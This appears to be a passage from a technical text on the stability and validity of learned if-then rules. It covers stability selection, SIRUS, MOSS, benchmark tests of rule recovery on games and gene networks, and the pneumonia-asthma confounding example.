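The three runs differ only in their random seeds, so comparing them tests whether a rule depends on the learner's random choices. All three use the same data, including any coincidences in it. Runs 1 and 2 missed the Monday rule only because they ran out of time. With a longer time limit, the rule's selection frequency would rise from 1/3 to 3/3 without any new evidence about the machines.

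A learner with no random choices is the extreme case. If the program tried every combination in alphabetical order, a hundred runs on the same records would return identical rule sets. The Jaccard index would be 1, and every rule, including the Monday rule, would have a selection frequency of 100 per cent. That result would only confirm that the program is deterministic. Fixing the seed of a randomized learner produces the same result.

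Resampling changes the records, so it can make a coincidental rule recur less often. In the coin-flip data from the discussion of chance patterns, about two of the 9,120 three-condition rules were right for all 12 records they covered. If a program keeps its 30 best rules, both coincidences appear in every reseeded run. If each run instead uses a random 50 of the 100 records, the two rules still look perfect, because removing records can't make a perfect rule wrong, but each now covers only about six records. Around 9,120/2⁶ = 142 rules are perfect on six records by luck, and the program keeps only 30, so each coincidence has a selection frequency of roughly 20 per cent. A true rule that covers many more records would still rank well above these.

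The weakening depends on the learner. The Monday rule has a confidence of 100 per cent in any half-sample that contains at least one of the five Monday machines, and about 97 per cent of half-samples contain one. The factory's program has no minimum coverage, so given enough time it would accept the rule in nearly all half-samples. If it required a rule to cover at least five machines, the Monday rule would appear in only about 3 per cent of half-samples, because all five machines would have to be drawn.

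Resampling also can't replace fresh data. Two random halves of the same records share half their records on average, so a strong coincidence in the full set tends to be strong in most halves too.

The tag rule shows a different limit of recurrence as evidence. An average half-sample contains 25 tagged machines, of which 20 failed. The rule's confidence of 80 per cent is exactly the program's minimum, so small fluctuations would push it below that minimum in nearly half of the half-samples. A true rule with the same confidence and coverage would drop out just as often. With a minimum of 60 per cent, the tag rule would appear in almost every half-sample, because the full set of records, from which the halves are drawn, reflects the inspectors' habits.

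### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned resampling into a filter with a guarantee. They wrote about choosing input variables, but the method carries over if candidate rules take the place of variables:

1. Choose a learner and set it to return about q rules.
2. Draw a random half of the records, without replacement.
3. Run the learner on that half and note the rules.
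4. Repeat this about 100 times and calculate each rule's selection frequency.
5. Keep the rules whose frequency is at least π, a threshold usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

If p is the number of candidates and V the number of false rules that pass, then under certain assumptions

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

where E(V) is the expected value of V. For the 9,920 candidates counted earlier, with q = 30 rules per half-sample and a threshold of π = 0.8, the bound is 900/(0.6 × 9,920), or about 0.15. In data without any real patterns, a single run would still return about 30 rules, all of them false. Stability selection would let through one false rule in about seven such analyses, or fewer. To bring the bound below 0.05, the analyst could set the learner to return 17 rules instead of 30.

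The reasoning behind the formula is easiest to follow in Shah and Samworth's version (*Variable selection with error control*, 2011), which splits the records into two halves with none in common. If a false rule has a chance of q/p, here 0.3 per cent, of being among the rules from one half, its chance of being among the rules from both is the square of that, or about 1 in 109,000, because the halves are independent.

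Repeating the split 50 times gives 100 half-samples. A rule that appears in 80 of them is missing from 20, and those 20 belong to at most 20 of the 50 pairs. The rule must therefore appear in both halves of at least 30 pairs, or 60 per cent, which is where 2π − 1 comes from. If a rule appears in both halves of 1 in 109,000 pairs on average, the probability that it does so in at least 60 per cent of the pairs is at most 1/(109,000 × 0.6). Across 9,920 rules, these bounds add up to 0.15.

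The argument holds only when each subsample contains half the data. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), which combines stability selection with another learning method, notes that larger subsamples would require a different bound. It also advises setting q, the number of variables selected in each run, high enough for the learner to return every true variable. If the real problem has 50 true rules and each run returns 30, every run will leave out at least 20 of them.

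Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried the method on 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2, with activity measurements for 4,088 genes. They picked six genes that were strongly associated with vitamin production and shuffled the values of all the others among the samples to remove any link with vitamin production. The lasso, tuned in the usual way for prediction, selected 14 of the shuffled genes. When they ranked the genes by selection frequency instead, the top four were all unshuffled, but the other two unshuffled genes didn't stand out.

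### Why rules strain the guarantee

The original bound assumes that the records are independent, that the learner does no worse than random guessing, and that the false candidates are "exchangeable". False candidates are exchangeable if swapping any two of them would not change the probability of any pattern of selections. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that exchangeability is a stronger assumption than one would wish, but report that the bound held up well in their examples with real data.

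Rules are far from exchangeable, because a learner may be much more likely to select false rules of some lengths or levels of coverage than others. Suppose that it only chooses from 500 of the 9,920 candidates, because the rest cover too few records. The correct value of p is then 500, and the bound is 3 false rules, about twenty times the 0.15 that an analyst would get by counting all the candidates.

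Overlap also makes it harder to separate true rules from false ones. Some hot machines are also overloaded, so "hot AND blue" predicts failure better than chance even though the blue casing is irrelevant. The learner will return such a rule far more often than one about casing colour alone. The formula requires each rule to be classed as true or false, but for rules that share conditions there often isn't a clear answer.

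Shah and Samworth avoid the question. They argue that an exact definition of "signal" and "noise" doesn't help, and bound a different number: how many candidates pass the filter although the learner rarely selects them. If "rarely" means in at most a share θ of half-samples, then

expected number that pass ≤ θ/(2π − 1) × expected number of such candidates in one run

This holds for any learner and any number of paired halves, even a single pair. It requires neither exchangeability nor better-than-random selection, but the records must still be independent and come from one population. With θ = q/p = 0.3 per cent and π = 0.8, at most about 1 in 200 of the rarely selected rules that a single run returns would be kept, which is again no more than 0.15 rules.

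The number is the same as before, but the guarantee is weaker because it covers only rules that the learner seldom picks, not false rules that it picks often. With a minimum confidence of 60 per cent, the tag rule would be in nearly every half-sample, so it wouldn't count as an error.

The bounds can also be too cautious. Shah and Samworth tightened theirs by making mild assumptions about how selection frequencies are distributed, then compared the two versions on data for 1,908 genes from 62 colon tissue samples, 40 of them from tumours. In one setting, where they allowed an average of 0.5 rarely selected genes, the original bound resulted in 1.1 genes being selected on average and a classification error of 21.7 per cent, compared with 5.1 genes and 15.8 per cent for the tighter bound. The original bound's stricter threshold had evidently removed useful genes along with the noise.

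### How substitutes split the vote

A true pattern can miss the threshold because several rules describe it. The factory's program keeps only whichever of the heat and fan rules it tries first, so over 100 half-samples each would appear about 50 times. With a threshold of 0.8, the analyst would discard both, although every run had found the pattern. If a warning lamp also lit up whenever the motor was hot, the program would sometimes keep the lamp rule instead, and each rule's frequency would fall to about a third. The tag rule's frequency isn't split this way because no other rule describes the same pattern.

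As a remedy, Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention counting how often at least one member of a related set appears. The heat rule appears in two of the three factory runs and the fan rule in one, but every run has at least one of them. The coverage similarity used earlier to match rules can define the groups. It doesn't depend on the outcomes, so the grouping doesn't favour rules that happen to fit those outcomes.

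A large group of false rules has many chances to appear, so the analyst has to apply the bound to groups, with p as the number of groups and q as the average number of groups with a selected member. A group's frequency shows only that the pattern recurs, and doesn't help the analyst choose between heat and fan.

Imperfect correlation has a milder effect. In simulations with the lasso, Shah and Samworth's method usually recovered more than 75 per cent of the true variables that an ideal threshold would have found. It did less well when the correlation between neighbouring variables reached 0.75, because selection frequencies then spread between 0 and 1 instead of separating into high and low. It still recovered a sizeable share at 0.9.

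Correlation can also make an irrelevant input recur. Suppose a vibration sensor reacts to both hot motors and worn bearings. The lasso penalises the total size of the weights, so it can favour one weight on vibration over two weights on the real causes. Because the correlation exists in the population, the lasso may select vibration in nearly every half-sample, and more data won't help. Meinshausen and Bühlmann multiply each input's penalty by a random factor in every run. In some runs the penalty on vibration is then large enough that the lasso drops it, which lowers its selection frequency. With this change, all six unshuffled genes in the vitamin data ranked above every shuffled one.

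*2D Stability Selection* (2026) adds random noise to the inputs, again to exclude irrelevant variables that correlate with relevant ones. *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (2024) measures the stability of the whole selection instead of that of each variable, and uses this measure to choose a penalty that gives stable results with as little loss of accuracy as possible.

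### SIRUS: rules that recur within a forest

A random forest combines many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the records and restricted at each split to a random part of the inputs. It predicts well, but nobody can read thousands of trees. Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019), in *SIRUS*, extract a short list of rules from such a forest by keeping those that recur across its trees. Their algorithm works as follows:

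1. Divide the range of each numerical input into ten parts with equal numbers of records, and allow splits only at the boundaries.
2. Grow several thousand trees, by default with at most two splits on any path.
3. Turn every path, including those that stop partway down a tree, into a rule.
4. Keep the rules that appear in more than a chosen share of the trees.
5. Remove any rule whose predictions follow from those of more frequent rules.
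6. Predict by averaging the outputs of the remaining rules.

Each rule gives one probability if its conditions hold and another if they don't. For 887 Titanic passengers, one rule gives men a 19 per cent probability of survival and everyone else 74 per cent.

The fixed boundaries deal with the threshold problem described earlier, but they aren't enough to make a method stable. Bénard and colleagues gave competing methods the same boundaries when measuring stability, and SIRUS was still clearly more stable overall.

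One test of SIRUS used data from a semiconductor production line, with 590 measurements for each of 1,567 products, 104 of which had failed inspection. SIRUS produced six rules and had an error of 0.30. Error here is the chance of ranking a random failed product as less likely to fail than a random good one. A full random forest had an error of 0.29, and a single decision tree had 0.48, hardly better than guessing, which would give 0.50. Two SIRUS models trained on different parts of the data shared four or five of their six rules on average.

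RuleFit and Node harvest also take their rules from collections of trees, but they then fit weights to the rules and drop most of them. Bénard and colleagues ran each method twice on exactly the same semiconductor data. RuleFit and Node harvest each returned quite different lists in the two runs, while SIRUS returned the same list. The weighting step is probably part of the reason, because rules from a forest overlap heavily and RuleFit selects among them with the lasso, which chooses arbitrarily among correlated inputs. Bénard and colleagues found that adding a weighting step to SIRUS could reduce its stability considerably and hardly improved its accuracy.

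A larger comparison used 19 public data sets with 155 to 8,124 records, on subjects such as credit, heart disease and spam. The table gives averages calculated from the published results. Stability is the Dice coefficient between two models' rule sets.

| Method | Number of rules | Stability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 16 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Single decision tree (CART) | 9 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
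| Node harvest | 30 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| RuleFit | 23 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Random forest | | | 0.09 |

SIRUS is more than twice as stable as RuleFit but has a slightly higher error. Much of the disagreement between retrained rule learners therefore comes from the method rather than the data, which agrees with what Bertsimas and Digalakis found for decision trees.

These scores are less impressive as evidence that the rules are true. Bénard and colleagues define stability using two independent samples, but real data sets rarely come with a second one, so they used cross-validation. They divided each data set into ten parts and trained ten models, each on nine parts. Any two models therefore share eight-ninths of their training records. A coincidence in the shared records can easily appear in both models, so a stability of 0.73 would probably be lower with independent samples.

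SIRUS is designed to be repeatable on identical data. It keeps adding trees until the estimated overlap between its rules and those from a second run on the same records reaches 95 per cent. This removes the effect of the seed, which helps an engineer who reruns an analysis. But agreement between these runs, like agreement between runs of a deterministic learner, provides no evidence about the production line.

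SIRUS also does not require a rule to appear in most of the trees. For the semiconductor data, the threshold was 4 per cent. This is stricter than it sounds, because the 590 measurements allow 5,310 different first splits, and each would appear in about 0.02 per cent of the trees if they were spread evenly. But Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound applies only to thresholds above 50 per cent, so it does not limit the number of false rules in a SIRUS list.

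How often a rule recurs also depends on how the trees are built. Trees tend to split on inputs with many categories, such as postcodes, whether or not those inputs matter. Bénard and colleagues warn that SIRUS is therefore likely to return irrelevant rules about such inputs, and recommend regrouping the categories or leaving the inputs out. Any particular long rule, by contrast, rarely recurs, because so many are possible. With 100 inputs, there are about a thousand possible rules with one split, a million with two and ten billion with three. When the trees were allowed three splits, three-split rules reached the final list in only four of the 19 data sets. If a machine failed only when three conditions coincided, SIRUS could easily miss the full rule.

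Bénard and colleagues also prove that, with enough records and under some technical conditions, SIRUS returns the same list from any two independent samples. Which list it returns depends on the population the records come from. If that population is the first factory's machines, with its inspectors and their tags, the tag rule can remain on the list however many records are used.

An earlier method, signed iterative random forests, looks for combinations of inputs that recur across forests and records whether each input has to be high or low. It gives no thresholds, so it might report that high temperature and high load matter together, which is harder to act on than a rule with a limit of 90 degrees. But without thresholds, nobody has to decide whether 90 and 92 degrees are the same condition.

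### MOSS: trading some recurrence for accuracy

The most frequent rules are not necessarily the best combination. Suppose the factory can keep only two rules, and a forest gives frequencies of 0.9 for the tag rule, 0.8 for the heat rule and 0.7 for the bearing rule. The tag and heat rules together miss 20 failures and give 10 false alarms. (As before, 20 of the 40 tagged failures had a worn bearing.) Replacing the tag rule with the bearing rule lowers the total frequency from 1.7 to 1.5 but removes all 30 errors.

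*MOSS* automates this trade. It generates about 1,000 candidate rules from a random forest, as SIRUS does, and records each rule's selection frequency Πᵢ. It then looks for the rule set with the smallest prediction error, subject to two limits:

sum of Πᵢ over the selected rules ≥ ε

number of selected rules ≤ k

The error includes a small penalty on the rules' weights. When ε is at its highest possible value, the program must select the k most frequent rules. As ε falls, it can replace some of them with less frequent rules that fit better. Solving the problem for many values of ε shows how much accuracy is gained for each loss of stability. Checking every possible rule set would take far too long, so the program replaces the error function with a series of simpler approximations and refines them until it reaches the optimum.

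The main comparison covers 30 data sets with numeric outcomes, using 15 rules per method and ten-fold cross-validation. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the rules explain in new cases. The FIRE method selects rules mainly for accuracy. The averages again come from the published results for each data set.

| Method | Stability | R² |
|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| MOSS, high ε | 0.56 | 0.64 |
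| RuleFit | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| FIRE | 0.29 | 0.64 |

With high ε, MOSS is about as accurate as FIRE and nearly twice as stable, so a set of accurate rules doesn't have to change completely from run to run. The paper's claim that MOSS beats existing methods on both stability and accuracy is too strong, because SIRUS had the higher stability score on 28 of the 30 data sets. The paper treats MOSS and SIRUS as equally stable on 24 of them because their scores are within one standard error, but those standard errors are often above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

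RuleFit was the most accurate of the readable methods in Bénard and colleagues' comparison but the least accurate here. One likely reason is the limit of 15 rules here, since RuleFit used 23 on average in their comparison. The tasks and software also differed, so neither result settles how accurate RuleFit is in general.

One case study in *MOSS*, on seabird diets, used 18,000 feather samples and 11 inputs to predict a bird's position in the food chain. SIRUS explained 30 per cent of the variation with ten rules. FIRE explained 59 per cent, but none of its rules appeared in every repetition. MOSS explained 57 per cent, and five of its rules appeared every time. One pattern in those five rules is that seabirds in American Samoa are higher in the food chain.

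The paper presents these patterns as ecological findings that are stable enough to trust. Their recurrence shows that they don't depend on a few particular samples. But every repetition drew on the same collection of feathers. If the American Samoan feathers had happened to come from years with unusual prey, the rule about American Samoa would have recurred just as reliably.

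## How often do rule learners recover rules that are known in advance?

Researchers can't check the learned seabird rules against the true ones, which are unknown. To test a learner, they instead choose some rules, use them to label invented cases, train the learner on those cases and compare its rules with the originals. They also use games and published models of cells, whose rules are fully known. Learners in these tests have recovered anywhere from none to all of the true rules, and in one test the most accurate learner recovered none.

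### Precision and recall of rules

Two numbers describe the result. Precision is the share of learned rules that are true, and recall is the share of true rules that the learner found. For a learned rule set A and the true rule set T:

precision = |A ∩ T| / |A|

recall = |A ∩ T| / |T|

The factory has two true rules, one about heat and load and one about worn bearings. The table shows the three runs' scores by exact match and by the coverage match introduced earlier, which counts two rules as the same if they pick out nearly the same machines.

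| | Precision, exact | Recall, exact | Precision, coverage | Recall, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 2/3 | 2/2 | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| Run 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| Run 3 | 2/4 | 2/2 | 2/4 | 2/2 |

Run 2 scores worst of the three by exact match. Yet its fan rule predicts almost as well as the heat rule, while run 3 contains the Monday coincidence. The fan rule counts toward run 2's score under coverage matching, which ranks run 2 ahead of run 3. The exact score is still the better choice for an engineer who wants to prevent failures.

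Exact matching can also reject a rule set that is entirely correct. *An Empirical Investigation into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning* (Beck and Fürnkranz, 2021) gives the example of parity, which depends on whether the number of inputs switched on is odd or even. With five inputs, defining parity directly takes 16 rules, but eight are enough with helper concepts, such as the parity of the last two inputs. For R inputs the numbers are 2^(R−1) and 2(R−1), so ten inputs need 512 rules or 18. The two versions always give the same answer, but a learner that found the short one would have a recall of zero against the long one.

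### Eight ways to win at tic-tac-toe

Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, tested a network whose inner units are candidate rules. A final OR unit predicts the outcome if at least one of the rules applies. Each condition j in a rule has a weight wⱼ, which stands for the probability that the rule requires that condition. If xⱼ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, the rule's output is

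a × (1 − w₁(1 − x₁)) × (1 − w₂(1 − x₂)) × …

The number a lies between 0 and 1 and allows for relevant conditions that the data leave out. (Negative weights, for conditions that must be absent, work in the same way.)

Suppose a is 1 and a rule at the factory has weights of 0.9 for "hot", 0.8 for "overloaded" and 0.1 for "blue casing". A hot, overloaded, white machine gets 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. A hot, blue machine at normal load gets 1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. After training, the program turns each weight into 0, 1 or −1. It takes the weights one at a time and checks whether keeping or dropping the condition gives the smaller error on the training data, rather than rounding at 0.5. This should prevent interchangeable conditions from all being dropped.

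One test used 958 finished games of tic-tac-toe, labelled by whether X had won. The true rule set has eight rules, one for each row, column and diagonal. Another test used a standard puzzle, the second Monk's problem, which has 432 cases and six inputs. The outcome is positive if exactly two inputs have their first value. Describing this condition takes 15 rules, one for each pair of inputs.

Perreault and colleagues compared their network with the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), an earlier rule network that adds up weighted rules in its last layer, and with optimal decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees. The figures are averages over five runs on different parts of the data. The F1 score measures how well the model predicts, with a maximum of 100.

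| | Tic-tac-toe: F1 | Rules learned | True rules found | Monk's problem: F1 | Rules learned | True rules found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural logic network | 100 | 8.0 | 100% | 79 | 18.6 | 53% |
| RRL | 100 | 313.6 | 75% | 95 | 101.0 | 0% |
| Decision diagram | 84 | 29.8 | 0% | 67 | 16.6 | 20% |

On tic-tac-toe, RRL predicted perfectly and found six of the eight true rules on average. But it also produced more than 300 others, so its precision was about 2 per cent, and someone who didn't already know the game could hardly have picked out the true ones. Perreault and colleagues conclude that what RRL learned is spread over the weights of hundreds of small rules, many of them about a single square. The decision diagrams found no true rules. Like the factory's trees, they start every path with the same test, which adds unnecessary conditions.

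On the Monk's problem, RRL made the best predictions, with a lead of 16 points in F1, but found none of the true rules. A plausible reason is that the outcome depends on a count, which a weighted sum of small rules can represent without listing all 15 pairs.

The neural logic network did worse on this problem than one of the published figures suggests. Perreault and colleagues report 24 per cent "excess" rules, calculated as (18.6 − 15)/15. This formula compares only the number of rules, so a learner with 15 wrong rules would have no excess. About eight of the network's 18.6 rules were true, which gives a precision of about 0.43.

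### A shortcut on the diagonals

Different runs of the neural logic network could also give different rules with perfect accuracy. In a preliminary test, one model found the rules for the three rows and three columns but replaced each diagonal rule with one under which X has won if there is no O on that diagonal. Counting only exact matches, its precision and recall were both 6/8.

The shortcut always works on a finished game. Any winning line for O puts an O on both diagonals, because every row and column crosses both and the diagonals share the centre square. So if a diagonal has no O, O has not won. The game must then have ended in a win for X or with a full board, and on a full board a diagonal without an O is three Xs, so X has won either way. The shortcut doesn't work for rows, because O can win in one row while another has no O.

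The shortcut fails on an unfinished game. An empty board, for example, has no O on either diagonal, but X hasn't won. The rule is correct for all finished games, which is where the data came from, but it is still the wrong definition of winning. More finished games would never expose the error, so someone would have to show the model a board from the middle of a game.

Perreault and colleagues think such variants may offer insight, but warn that different users may draw different conclusions from the same data. One version of their program reached an F1 score of 100 with all ten seeds. Since the shortcut also gives perfect predictions, a run could reach that score without finding the true diagonals.

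### Recovering the rules of gene networks

A Boolean network is a simple model of how genes switch each other on and off. Each gene is either on or off, and fixed rules determine its next state from the current state of all the genes. Perreault and colleagues used four published networks and trained the learner on only some of the possible transitions between states. The table shows accuracy on transitions the learner had not seen.

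| Network | Genes | True rules | 8% of transitions | 16% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammalian cell cycle | 10 | 23 | 92.4% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Fission yeast | 10 | 24 | 91.6% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Budding yeast | 12 | 54 | 97.0% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Thale cress flower | 15 | 28 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 40 per cent of the transitions, the program also found every rule needed for the predictions. The largest network was the easiest because the same percentage of transitions gave the program far more data. Ten genes have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, so 8 per cent is about 82 transitions, whereas 8 per cent of the 32,768 states of 15 genes is about 2,600.

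NN-LFIT, an older method that trains an ordinary neural network and then extracts rules from it, was more accurate than the program on both ten-gene networks when trained on 8 per cent of the transitions. On fission yeast it still led with 16 per cent of the transitions, reaching 99.8 per cent accuracy. With more data it came very close to 100 per cent but never reached it, and it exceeded the five-hour time limit on the two larger networks. LF1T, a purely symbolic method, did reach 100 per cent on fission yeast with 80 per cent of the transitions, although Perreault and colleagues write that no rival method achieved perfect accuracy.

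The published rule lists show why exact recovery is hard to score. In the mammalian network, one true rule switches gene 9 on if gene 5 is off and gene 6 is on. Two other true rules also switch gene 9 on, one if genes 5 and 10 are both off and the other if genes 6 and 10 are both on. Gene 10 is always either on or off, so these two rules cover every case of the first. The program left out the first rule, which lowers its recall even though no observation of the network could reveal the omission. In the thale cress network, the program split one true rule, "if gene 7 is on, switch on gene 15", into two, one for when gene 10 is on and one for when it is off.

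A list for budding yeast, learned from too little data, contains a real error. Two true rules switch on gene 9 under these conditions:

- gene 6 off AND gene 7 on AND gene 9 on AND gene 10 on
- gene 6 off AND gene 7 on AND gene 9 on AND gene 11 off

The program merged them into "gene 6 off AND gene 7 on AND gene 9 on". The merged rule is too general, because it also applies when gene 10 is off and gene 11 is on. Another true rule gives the same answer in the half of those states where gene 8 is off. The merged rule is therefore wrong in 64 of the 4,096 possible states, and for only one of the 12 genes, so the mistake barely lowers accuracy.

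Apart from this merger, the program missed two redundant rules and found the other 50. Its list has 51 rules, so its precision is 50/51 (0.98) and its recall is 50/54 (0.93). Despite these high scores, the list would mislead a biologist about what switches on gene 9.

### Formulas of rising complexity

*Interpretable Classification via a Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators* (Wei and Zhu, 2024) describes a network in which training sets each unit to act as either AND or OR. Every value in the network is +1 for true or −1 for false. An AND unit outputs the smallest of its inputs, which is +1 only if all of them are +1, and an OR unit outputs the largest.

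Wei and Zhu's first test used four formulas with three yes-or-no inputs. They generated 50,000 cases, labelled them with the formula and trained on half. The network predicted almost perfectly and recovered the structure of all four formulas. For (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT x₃, for example, it returned the rules "x₁ AND NOT x₃" and "x₂ AND NOT x₃", which together are equivalent to the formula. RRL failed to recover the formulas, even when given negated inputs. In one case it listed the true rule, "x₁ AND NOT x₂ AND x₃", alongside two false ones, "x₁" and "x₂". RRL attaches a weight to each rule, so a list without the weights doesn't fully show what it learned.

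Harder formulas had up to nine inputs and 150,000 cases. One of them was

(x₁ AND x₂ AND NOT x₃) OR (x₄ AND x₅ AND x₇) OR (NOT x₈ AND x₉)

Wei and Zhu's network returned exactly these three parts. RRL dropped the condition "NOT x₃" and added a false rule, "x₇ AND x₉". With negated inputs, it shortened "NOT x₈ AND x₉" to "x₉", an overgeneralisation like the one in the yeast network.

These tests show that the network can search a large space of formulas, but little about how well it learns from scarce data. Three yes-or-no inputs have only eight combinations, so 25,000 training cases will usually contain every combination many times. Nine inputs have 512 combinations, with about 146 training cases for each on average, though some combinations are much rarer because each input has its own random probability of being on. The comparison also lists only one rule set per formula and method, so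 it doesn't show how often another seed would find the same rules.

### One task, 200 starting points

An older paper, *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017), measured how often different runs of one model find a correct answer. Its task was inductive logic programming, which looks for rules about relations between things, such as "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of Z and Z is a parent of Y". The user supplies a template that limits the form of the rules. The program lists every rule that fits, gives each a random starting weight and trains the weights like those of a neural network.

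The program was trained 200 times on each of 20 small tasks, with new starting weights each time. A run succeeded if its rules gave almost exactly the right answers for new examples.

| Task | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 11 tasks, including "less than" and "father" | 100% |
| Grandparent | 96.5% |
| Node with two children | 95% |
| Graph colouring | 94.5% |
| Length of a list | 92.5% |
| Uncle | 70% |
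| Node next to a red one | 50.5% |
| Even numbers, by steps of two | 48.5% |
| Divisible by five | 14% |
| Divisible by three | 10% |

(The text of the paper gives 30 per cent for divisibility by five, which doesn't match its detailed results.)

To learn divisibility by three from the numbers 0 to 6, the program had to construct two helper relations, "two more than" and "three more than". Only one run in ten succeeded, learning a rule that holds for numbers of any size: zero is divisible by three, and so is any number three more than a number divisible by three. Success depended on the template as well as the starting weights. The 11 tasks with a perfect score also include a version of learning even numbers that uses "odd" as its helper relation instead of "two more than".

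Evans and Grefenstette consider this dependence on luck a minor problem. They recommend training about 100 times and keeping the run with the smallest error on the training data. If each run has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that all 100 fail is about 1 in 38,000. They argue that the selected rules will also hold for new data, because the program can express only general rules and cannot memorise single cases.

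The remedy works because an unlucky run gets stuck at a solution that doesn't fit the training data. It would not help at the factory, where all three runs make the same ten errors on the records. The experiment therefore shows how often training fails to find a good solution, and is less informative about runs that are equally accurate.

Successful runs could also learn different rules. In a task with images of digits, the program had to decide whether the left number was smaller than the right one. One run learned the relation "less than" and applied it to the two numbers. Another marked all the numbers above the left one, step by step, and checked whether the right number was among them. Both solutions are correct, so a success rate of 100 per cent doesn't mean that 200 runs found the same rules.

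Memory limited the method to small problems and to relations between at most two things. Beck and Fürnkranz also object that it only weighs rules from predefined templates, so no hidden concept can emerge by itself. Evans and Grefenstette, however, describe their helper relations as invented. Both descriptions are partly right, because the template fixes the number of helpers and training determines what they mean. Much of the later work, including RRL and the networks of Perreault and colleagues and of Wei and Zhu, replaced relations with rules about the properties of a single case. Such rules can express that a machine is hot, but not that two machines share a supplier unless someone adds a column for it. However, these networks can learn from tables with thousands of records.

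### Noise, correlated inputs and hidden causes

Most of these tests are easier than real problems because the labels contain no errors, the data include every input that matters, and the learner can express the true rules.

Perreault and colleagues include one problem that does not meet the last condition. A balance scale tips to the side with the larger product of weight and distance. The problem has four inputs with five values each, which gives 625 cases. One line of arithmetic gives the answer for every case, but if-then rules can do so only by listing the cases. The neural logic network learned between 72 and 94 rules, depending on how it treated the inputs, and had an F1 score of only 54 to 58. None of those rules is the law of the lever, and a reader who saw only the rules might not guess that a simple law exists.

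Evans and Grefenstette tested noise by giving some training examples the wrong label. With 10 per cent of labels wrong, the error on new data stayed at zero to three decimal places in four of six tasks and rose slightly in the other two. With 20 per cent wrong, it rose in all six. But every run had succeeded on these six tasks without noise, so the test does not show how noise affects harder tasks such as divisibility. They also measured prediction error, not whether the rules were still the right ones. The planted-rule experiment of Liu, Zhang and Wong is better evidence on this question because it checked for the true rule.

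Wei and Zhu drew their inputs independently, which prevents substitutes such as the factory's fan. Where inputs are correlated, a learner can blend several true rules, as in Ross and colleagues' experiment, or find a shortcut, as in tic-tac-toe. The squares on finished boards are not independent because play stops as soon as someone wins, so "no O on the diagonal" works as well as "three Xs".

Hidden causes limit recall. Suppose the factory had not recorded load, and that 60 of 100 hot machines failed because they were also overloaded. For those failures, even an ideal learner could return only IF hot THEN failure, which is right 60 per cent of the time. It would find at most one of the two true rules, the one about bearings. The neural logic network would set the number a to 0.6 for the heat rule. This could mean that a condition is missing, but a would also be 0.6 if heat alone caused failure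 in a random 60 per cent of hot machines. Perreault and colleagues generated some data with hidden conditions, but they used them to compare two ways of calculating probabilities, not to test whether their network recovers the rules.

The question is much harder to answer for their medical example, where the true rules aren't known. Using records of 400 patients, they combined the networks from five training runs and found four rules that identify chronic kidney disease without error. A similar procedure with RRL gave 13 rules that also made no errors, most of them about a single measurement. Both sets use eight of the 24 inputs, but not the same eight. Perreault and colleagues caution that classifying so few patients perfectly doesn't prove the rules are exact, and they offer the rules only as suggestions for medical experts to investigate.

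## Can a rule recur in every run, predict well and still misdescribe the world?

It can. In a well-known example, several kinds of model learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The rule predicted deaths in those records correctly, but doctors who used it to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients who needed intensive care.

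### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a project centred on Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods, including a rule learner, a neural network and logistic regression, using the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. Each record had 46 inputs, such as age, temperature and whether the patient had asthma. It also showed whether the patient died in hospital, and about 11 per cent did. The researchers trained the methods on 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

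All eight models predicted well. Of the 30 per cent of test patients whom each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5 per cent died.

The 1997 paper lists asthma as an input but doesn't mention the rule. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author also worked on the earlier study, reports that on one of the project's data sets the rule learner returned IF asthma THEN lower risk of death. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous. The 2015 paper's explanation is that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. In the slides for a 2017 talk, *Transparent ML*, Caruana adds a second cause, which is that people with a history of asthma tend to seek care sooner.

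Caruana and colleagues don't report how many asthma patients went to intensive care or how much that care helped them, so the explanation is plausible but not measured. The pattern itself has more support, because logistic regression learned it in the 1990s and Caruana and colleagues found it again in the 14,199 records with a newer type of model. That model adds up a separate risk score for each input and for a few pairs of inputs.

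### Why more runs and more records would confirm it

Invented figures show why the usual checks don't help. Suppose 11 per cent of all pneumonia patients die. Of those with asthma, 15 per cent would die with ordinary hospital care, but they receive intensive care, so only 6 per cent die.

Reseeding leaves the records unchanged, so every run produces the same 6 per cent death rate for patients with asthma. A held-out test gives about 6 per cent again, because its patients come from the same hospitals and received the same care. More records make the rule look even stronger. Among 800 patients with asthma, 48 die instead of the 88 expected at the general rate, a gap of about 4.5 standard deviations. Among 8,000 patients with the same death rate, the gap is about 14 standard deviations, which would pass any realistic correction for the number of rules searched.

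Records from other hospitals might not help either. The data already came from 23 states, and the rule would also hold at another hospital if its doctors treated asthma as a danger sign. This makes the asthma rule harder to expose than the factory's tag rule, which fails at the second factory. Cooper and colleagues also trained neural networks on samples of 100 to 6,000 patients and found little improvement beyond about 3,000. They concluded that more data with the same inputs from the same population would probably not improve the network's predictions.

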